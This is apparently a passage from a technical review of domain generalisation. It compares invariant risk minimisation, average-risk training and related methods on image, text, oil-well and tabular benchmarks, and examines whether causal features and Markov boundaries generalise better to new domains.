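Ranking the methods by worst-domain score reverses their ranking by average score. Salaudeen and Koyejo interpret TCRI's similar scores across domains as the stability expected from causal features. But there are only two classes, so random guessing would also score about 50% in every domain. TCRI leads on the worst domain with about that score, and scores 27 points below average-risk training in the ordinary domain. A lead on the worst domain is useful only if the score is well above chance.

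Salaudeen and Koyejo chose TCRI's settings by how independent its two representations were on validation data, while the other methods used validation accuracy. On Colored MNIST, TCRI scored 53.0% in the reversed domain and IRM 10.0%. But IRM reached 51.0% when its settings were chosen on validation data from the test domain, so most of the gap seems to come from the selection rule. Selecting for independence is still useful because it needs no data from the test domain.

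A newer comparison is Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, the same type of network as in DomainBed, on Waterbirds and on Spawrious, a set of AI-generated pictures of dogs. In the easy version of Spawrious, training pairs each breed mainly with one background, and in the hard version with two. The pairings change in the test. Medina and colleagues chose when to stop training by the mean of average and worst-group accuracy. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

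| Method | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 91.0 / 84.1 | 77.4 / 54.9 | 62.9 / 23.7 |
| IRM | 93.0 / 86.2 | 64.7 / 35.2 | 89.2 / 84.4 |
| DANN | 94.0 / 87.6 | 76.8 / 55.4 | 90.7 / 85.4 |
| Group DRO | 95.1 / 90.3 | 77.7 / 54.4 | 90.5 / 86.0 |
| eX2L (one version) | 94.3 / 88.1 | 82.2 / 66.3 | 89.6 / 87.5 |

DANN trains the features so that a second network can't identify which domain an image came from. eX2L, the paper's own method, trains one network to classify the dog or bird and another to classify the background, then penalises the first for using the same parts of the image as the second. Training the background network requires background labels.

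On Waterbirds, eX2L scored lower than Group DRO on average but higher in the worst group. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of measure. IRM beat average-risk training by 61 points in the worst group of Waterbirds but lost to it by 20 on the hard version of Spawrious. Some of IRM's advantage on Waterbirds may come from sampling, because average-risk training drew images at random while the other methods drew equally from each domain or group. Each result is an average of only three runs. DANN's worst-group score on the hard version of Spawrious has a standard deviation of nine points, so its lead over average-risk training there is weak evidence that it performs better.

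### Accuracy on the line

In many of these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in familiar domains also have higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such benchmarks can't test whether models are robust to spurious features. If spurious features did harm in the new domain, the models that relied on them most would be more accurate in training but less accurate in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that average-risk training succeeds on these datasets because they lack harmful shifts.

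The running example produces both patterns. Take three predictors that give the laboratory reading different weights:

| Weight on reading | Mean training risk | New laboratory, $v = 3$ | New laboratory, $v = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (causal) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 2.38 |
| 0.50 (average-risk) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 5.50 |

The reading is a spurious feature in both new laboratories. With $v = 3$, the predictors keep the same order as in training, so a benchmark made of such laboratories would always favour average-risk training. With $v = 20$, the order reverses and the causal predictor does better. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives theoretical support for a similar condition, under which a benchmark reliably tests for causal features if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new domain or become weak enough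 compared with the noise. The paper also shows that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation across models between accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in the new domain, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line".

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already written that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. They also doubted that the tasks were realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few.

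In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging over a mixed test set can produce accuracy on the line. They are answering the usual view that, because the pattern appears in so many datasets, harmful spurious correlations must be rare in practice and average-risk training is the sensible default. They used a gradient-based search to look for groups of test examples in which the pattern does not hold, and found such groups in widely used benchmarks. A search could always find a few examples that better models happen to get wrong, so the argument depends on the groups having something in common, which the paper reports they do.

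The benchmarks give good reason to use average-risk training when the goal is average accuracy on a mixed set of new images. They provide much less evidence about performance on a group of patients or images in which a shortcut's correlation with the label reverses, because that group may be too small to affect the average.

### Large pretrained models

Most recent methods start from a network pretrained on a very large set of web images. According to *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025), combining pretrained features with new ones has greatly raised benchmark scores, but it is unclear whether the training methods have improved or only the pretraining.

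Pretraining also makes it harder to say what a new domain is. For a network pretrained on millions of cartoons, cartoons aren't really a new domain, even if the benchmark holds them out. Yu et al. (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, raised this concern even about ImageNet, the much smaller collection of photographs used to pretrain DomainBed's networks. They propose training from scratch and testing on several held-out domains. This would make the comparison cleaner but less like real use, where hardly anyone starts from scratch.

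In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use. The 2026 comparisons of IRM with average-risk training described here can't settle whether he is right, because they all use small models.

### Text with planted shortcuts

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared the two objectives on text in which a shortcut does reverse. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a small, frozen language model, DistilBERT. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful (Amazon), the topic of a news article (AG News) and whether a film plot was a thriller or a romance (IMDB).

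They created the shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted words such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text to match its label, in 70% of texts in one training domain and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted words. In the third, they inserted nothing but selected texts so that an incidental feature, such as length, usually agreed with the label. Each shortcut then reversed in the test. Each cell gives the accuracy of average-risk training, then of IRM, in per cent:

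| Shortcut | Task | Familiar conditions | Reversed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the label | Amazon | 81.4 / 75.8 | 11.7 / 67.2 |
| | AG News | 81.0 / 76.9 | 41.7 / 79.8 |
| | IMDB | 81.2 / 79.0 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden variable | Amazon | 86.9 / 83.3 | 50.1 / 63.8 |
| | AG News | 86.2 / 74.5 | 24.4 / 69.9 |
| | IMDB | 74.0 / 71.8 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | Amazon | 84.3 / 78.8 | 54.4 / 72.1 |
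| | AG News | 92.6 / 88.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 |
| | IMDB | 79.4 / 71.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM lost between 2 and 12 points in familiar conditions and gained between 7 and 58 when the shortcut reversed. The theory predicts this trade-off. Freezing the language model probably helped, since a linear classifier can't easily memorise the training data.

However, Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the shifted data. Choosing it by validation accuracy in the training domains would have favoured average-risk training in all nine cases. The results for the hidden variable in the table above also need caution, because the runs for choosing $\lambda$ contradict them. In those runs, average-risk training beat IRM on this shortcut in every task, at every level of label noise and for every penalty weight.

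Other experiments used less artificial shortcuts. In one, models had to tell apart two professions, such as physician and nurse, from short biographies. The person's gender was the typical one for the profession in 99% of biographies in one training domain, 80% in the other, and none in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43% for average-risk training and 79% for IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text contains fewer other clues.

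In another test, they added the names of two actors to some film reviews, one mostly in positive reviews and the other mostly in negative ones. Here a strong penalty had a clear cost:

| Reviews | Average-risk training | IRM, $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4 | 67.1 |

Across all the test reviews, average-risk training scored 73.9% and IRM scored 70.4%. With $\lambda = 10$, IRM scored 74.5% but still relied a good deal on the names. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on how often we expect misleading names.

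In all these tests, the researchers made sure the shortcut varied between the training domains. It may not vary between natural domains. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker, He and Belinkov found in 2021 that IRM helped little when the domains were natural genres of text, and more when they were built to differ in a known bias.

### Oil wells as domains

Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, tested IRM on an industrial problem with natural domains. A drill bit can stick and then spin free, which damages the equipment. Sensors at the bit are expensive, so the task was to predict the severity of this motion from one minute of surface measurements. The data came from nine wells, six for training and three for testing, and no field had wells in both sets.

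The researchers compared ordinary training with IRM and with an adversarial method similar to DANN. They also retrained part of the ordinary and adversarial models on the first 10% of labelled data from each test well. The table gives the error, averaged over five runs for the models without local data:

| Model | Well 1 | Well 2 | Well 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.136 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
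| IRM | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial training | 0.122 | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary training, then local data | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial training, then local data | 0.095 | 0.058 | 0.088 |

IRM reduced the error by about 8% on average and adversarial training by about 11%. Models trained with either method also correctly classified many more of the severe events, most of which were rated as moderate by models trained the ordinary way. The gains are consistent across the wells, but two of the three test wells are in the same field, so the test covers only two new fields.

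Yahia and colleagues also had difficulty choosing settings. They held out whole wells for validation and found that the error depended strongly on which wells they chose. It tended to be low when the validation wells resembled most of the training wells. They averaged over three choices of validation wells to reduce this problem. However, they searched for the shared network design using only the adversarial model, which may have given that model a small advantage over IRM.

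Adding local data helped more than either method on the first two wells, even with an ordinary model. On the third well, it helped about as much. Retraining took about a minute and a half. But collecting local data requires sensors at the bit for the first part of the new well, and the model was built to avoid using those sensors.

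## Do known causal features generalise better on real tabular data?

IRM can perform worse than average-risk training for two reasons. As Kostin and colleagues explain, we often can't tell from the training domains which features are stable, and even when we can, those features may predict poorly in the domain we care about. We can set the first problem aside by having subject experts choose the causal features, then training ordinary models on them.

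Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared using only causal features with using every available feature on 16 prediction tasks. The causal features did not give better accuracy in the new domain on any of them.

### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

The tables describe people, patients, students and colleges. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for tabular data with natural shifts between domains. Nastl and Hardt sorted each task's features using published research, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. The *arguably causal* set adds features that plausibly affect the label, including some that the label may also affect. *Anti-causal* features are effects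 of the label.

Half of the tasks are listed here, with the number of features in each set:

| Task: predict | Training domains | Test domain | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other races | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| High income | Other US regions | New England | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Unemployment | High-school diploma or more | No diploma | 11 | 21 | 26 |
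| Voting | Other US regions | The South | 8 | 36 | 54 |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | Over 47 hours | 5 | 39 | 40 |
| High blood lead in children | Higher incomes | Near or below the poverty line | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Correct answer by a student | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The researchers trained tree ensembles such as XGBoost and several kinds of neural network. For the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also trained methods such as IRM and V-REx. For each method and feature set, they tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best validation accuracy in the training domains. This rule puts IRM at a disadvantage, as it did in DomainBed. It matters less for comparing feature sets, since tuning cannot bring back a feature they left out.

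### Accuracy in familiar and new domains

In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy inside and outside the training domains, within the margin of error. The models with arguably causal features did at least as well everywhere as those with only causal features, within the same margin. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone.

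Causal predictors didn't lose less accuracy between domains either. In seven tasks, they lost significantly more than models with all features. They lost less only when predicting death in hospital, because they predicted the most common label. Models with the arguably causal features lost about as much as those with all features in 15 of the 16 tasks.

IRM and the other causally motivated methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Their accuracy was usually between that of these models and that of ordinary models trained on the causal features.

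Each task has only one test set from outside the training domains, so the study measures accuracy under 16 particular shifts. It doesn't estimate the worst-case risk over many possible domains, which is the subject of the minimax theorem for causal predictors.

### Diabetes as an example

The diabetes task uses about 1.4 million responses to a US health survey. The four causal features are education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The arguably causal set adds 13 more, such as body mass index, income, exercise, alcohol and diet. These can affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis can also lead someone to eat differently or exercise more.

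The six anti-causal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, a recent cholesterol check, a past stroke, heart disease and health insurance. The remaining two are the state and the year of the survey.

The differences in accuracy are small. In Nastl and Hardt's plots, the predictors score about 87–88% on white respondents and 82–84% on the others, including one that always answers "no diabetes". That predictor's accuracy falls by 4.7 points in the new domain because about one in eight white respondents has diabetes, compared with about one in six of the others. The trained models lose between four and five points, so most of their loss probably comes from the higher rate of diabetes rather than from changes in how the features relate to diabetes.

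The choice of features matters much more for income, where the plotted accuracies in New England range from roughly 60% to 80%. The causal set contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are only arguably causal, because income can also affect them. A strict rule for choosing causes can therefore exclude most of the useful ones.

### Were the shifts too mild?

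The causal predictor in the running example becomes the better choice only once the laboratory noise passes a threshold, and the shifts in these 16 tasks may be too mild to reach such a point. Nastl and Hardt tested this idea in a simulation, where they trained models on 1,000 examples and then shifted different variables by increasing amounts. The causal features did better than all features together only under a strong shift that was limited to the effects of the label.

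Anti-causal features, which are effects of the label, also seem to have remained useful in the real data. Five tasks had such features, and in all five, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. If the anti-causal features had shifted severely, adding them would probably have reduced accuracy. In two of these tasks, however, models trained on the anti-causal features alone did extremely badly in the new domain, so some of the relationships between those features and the label had changed a good deal.

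Mild shifts cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the running example, the causal predictor has the same risk in every laboratory, so even under a mild shift it should lose less performance than other predictors. In the real tasks, causal predictors usually lost at least as much as the others.

Nastl and Hardt also suggest a theoretical reason to use all features. They argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest in the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, as in covariate shift, but not in general. In the running example, every combination of exposure, illness and reading can occur in each laboratory, so the laboratories are positive reweightings of one another, but their best predictors differ.

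### Missing causes

The 25 features in the diabetes task omit age and family history, two major risk factors. High blood pressure becomes more common with age, so it can partly stand in for age even though it doesn't cause diabetes.

A missing cause can explain both of the main findings. Suppose that part of the noise in the illness in the running example is really the effect of age, which the data don't record. In a new town with older residents, this effect is 2 units higher on average, while the laboratory still has noise $v = 2$:

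| Predictor | Risk in a familiar town | Risk in the older town |
|---|---|---|
| Causal ($b = 0$) | 2 | 6 |
| Average-risk ($b = 0.5$) | 1 | 2 |

The causal predictor performs worse in both towns, and its performance also drops more from one town to the other. The reading partly corrects for the change, as it did with the new treatment earlier.

Other evidence from Nastl and Hardt fits this explanation. When they removed non-causal features one at a time, accuracy in the new domain fell most after removing features that probably carry information about missing causes. In the income task, these included marital status and insurance through an employer, which reflect a person's economic circumstances. In the sepsis task, one was the hospital, and hospitals serve patients with different risks.

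*When Shift Happens* (2025) also attributes the problem to hidden variables, here ones that affect both the inputs and the label. In its simulations, as on real tables, average-risk methods came closer to the best achievable accuracy in new domains than methods designed to handle them.

### Mistakes in sorting the features

The researchers may have put some features in the wrong set. In the task about students' answers, for example, they counted the number of attempts at a problem as a cause of getting it right first time. This looks backwards, because a student who gets a problem wrong will usually try again. But a mistake like this gives the causal set an informative feature it shouldn't have, so the mistake can't explain why that set did badly.

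Nastl and Hardt checked for such errors by removing each causal feature in turn and adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also trained models on 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Except in the task about students' answers, no random subset significantly beat the full set in the new domain, and neither did any causal set with one feature removed. These checks make a single sorting error an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence against several errors at once, since the income task alone has about 8 million possible subsets.

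In the exceptional task, accuracy in the new schools improved when the models' inputs left out the skill each problem tested. The skill is clearly a cause of whether the student answers correctly, but the mix of skills differs a lot between schools. Perhaps the models learned details about the skills common in the training schools, and those details did not carry over to the new schools. Nastl and Hardt leave the explanation open.

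Algorithms that search for causes did not sort the features any better. The method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen returned no causes in five of the six tasks where the researchers could apply it. Two classic algorithms each identified high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although medical research suggests that diabetes contributes to high blood pressure instead.

### Changes in how the label arises

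Causal features are no longer guaranteed to generalise if the label depends differently on its causes in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists expect such changes. For example, smaller classes appear to have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

They also measured how much the relation between features and label changed in each task. The values were lowest for blood lead (0.01), hypertension (0.04) and diabetes (0.10), compared with at least 1.3 in every other task. Causal features had no advantage in these three tasks either, so a changing mechanism isn't necessary to explain the results. But the measure is rough. It exceeds 40 billion for the two intensive-care tasks, probably more because they have thousands of features than because of anything medical. A missing cause that becomes more common can also look like a change in the mechanism,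 and there is no way to distinguish the two from the data.

Of the four explanations, missing causes fit the evidence best. Mild shifts probably contribute by keeping the other features useful.

### Markov boundaries

The *Markov boundary* of a label is the smallest set of features that contains all the information in the table about the label. Under standard assumptions, it consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the running example, it contains both exposure and the laboratory reading.

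*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models predict better from the Markov boundary than from all features, using 3,450 generated regression tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 examples each. Knowing the true boundary reduced the typical error by a median of 35% for ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large weights), 12% for TabPFN (a network pretrained on synthetic tables) and 4% for XGBoost. XGBoost gained little because it already ignores many useless features.

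The benefit comes from having fewer weights to estimate. For least squares with $p$ normally distributed features that include the boundary, $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected extra risk from estimating the weights is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n - p - 1}$$

With 1,000 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this is 0.25 for 200 features and 0.02 for a boundary of 20 features. With hundreds of thousands of examples and 25 features, as in the diabetes task, it is close to zero, so there is almost nothing to gain from leaving out features.

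Leaving out a feature that belongs to the boundary harms performance in a way that more data cannot fix. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, missing one boundary feature always did more harm than adding one redundant feature. This helps to explain the results on real tables, because a model restricted to causes excludes the effects of the label by design.

In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the boundary. The table shows how much of it two algorithms found on average, and how often a model trained on the result beat the same model with all features, in per cent:

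| Features | Algorithm | Boundary found | Ridge wins | XGBoost wins | TabPFN wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Grow-Shrink | 61 | 35 | 44 | 39 |
| 100 | HITON-MB | 18 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 75 | 99 | 78 | 37 |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 49 | 58 | 56 | 1 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that estimated boundaries rarely help. That is fair for TabPFN, which never won more than 39% of the time, but too pessimistic for ridge regression and XGBoost with 200 features.

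The training and test data in these experiments come from the same distribution, so the results don't directly measure performance on new domains. Using a boundary gives no particular protection against a change of domain, because the boundary can include unstable effects of the label, such as the laboratory reading.

### Rules that must hold in every domain

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) tries to find the causes automatically with a simple model, which predicts "yes" only if a person passes each of a few rules, such as being above a certain age. The algorithm adds rules one at a time, skipping any rule where the label still depends on the domain among the people who fail it. It stops once the label no longer depends on the domain among the people who pass every rule chosen so far.

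In simulations with up to seven irrelevant features, this method relied only on the true causes in at least 96% of runs. The ordinary version, which has no invariance test, never did. Godon and colleagues then used six of the datasets from Nastl and Hardt's study, along with their lists of causal features. The invariant version picked more causal features than the ordinary one in four of them, but its error was never lower:

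| Dataset | Ordinary rules | Invariant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Students' answers | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| College completion | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Health-care use | 0.27 | 0.34 |

This confirms that preferring causal features lowers accuracy in familiar conditions. It doesn't show whether the preference protects accuracy in unfamiliar ones, because the researchers split each dataset at random and both halves contained the same domains. The invariance test itself may cause part of the loss. With hundreds of thousands of people, even a trivial difference between domains is statistically significant, so the algorithm may reject useful rules.

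### Evidence for causal knowledge

*CAFE* (2026) reports a more favourable result on US census data, the source of four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. It uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features, but doesn't exclude all variables that aren't causes. Its models kept 91.4–95.2% of their original performance when applied to Texas or Ohio instead of California, or to 2018 instead of 2014. In two of these three shifts, a rival method that builds features from correlations did worse than the raw features. This supports using causal knowledge as a guide, but doesn't contradict the finding that a model should not be limited to causes.

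*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) defends using only direct causes. Its model, trained on patients aged 75 or younger, predicted outcomes accurately for older ones. But high accuracy in one new group doesn't show that using only direct causes works better than using all features, and a difference in age may be a mild shift.

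Nastl and Hardt themselves point to two medical cases where causal knowledge might help. In one, researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the data, but only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model that treats asthma as a sign of low risk would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide whom to send home.

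In the other case, which resembles a change of laboratory, a hospital replaced its clinical information system in 2008. Models trained on raw records from 2001 and 2002 then became much less accurate. Models that used broader clinical concepts, which group different measurements of the same bodily quantity, remained surprisingly accurate. Nastl and Hardt consider this evidence for causal modelling only if those concepts reflect causal relationships.
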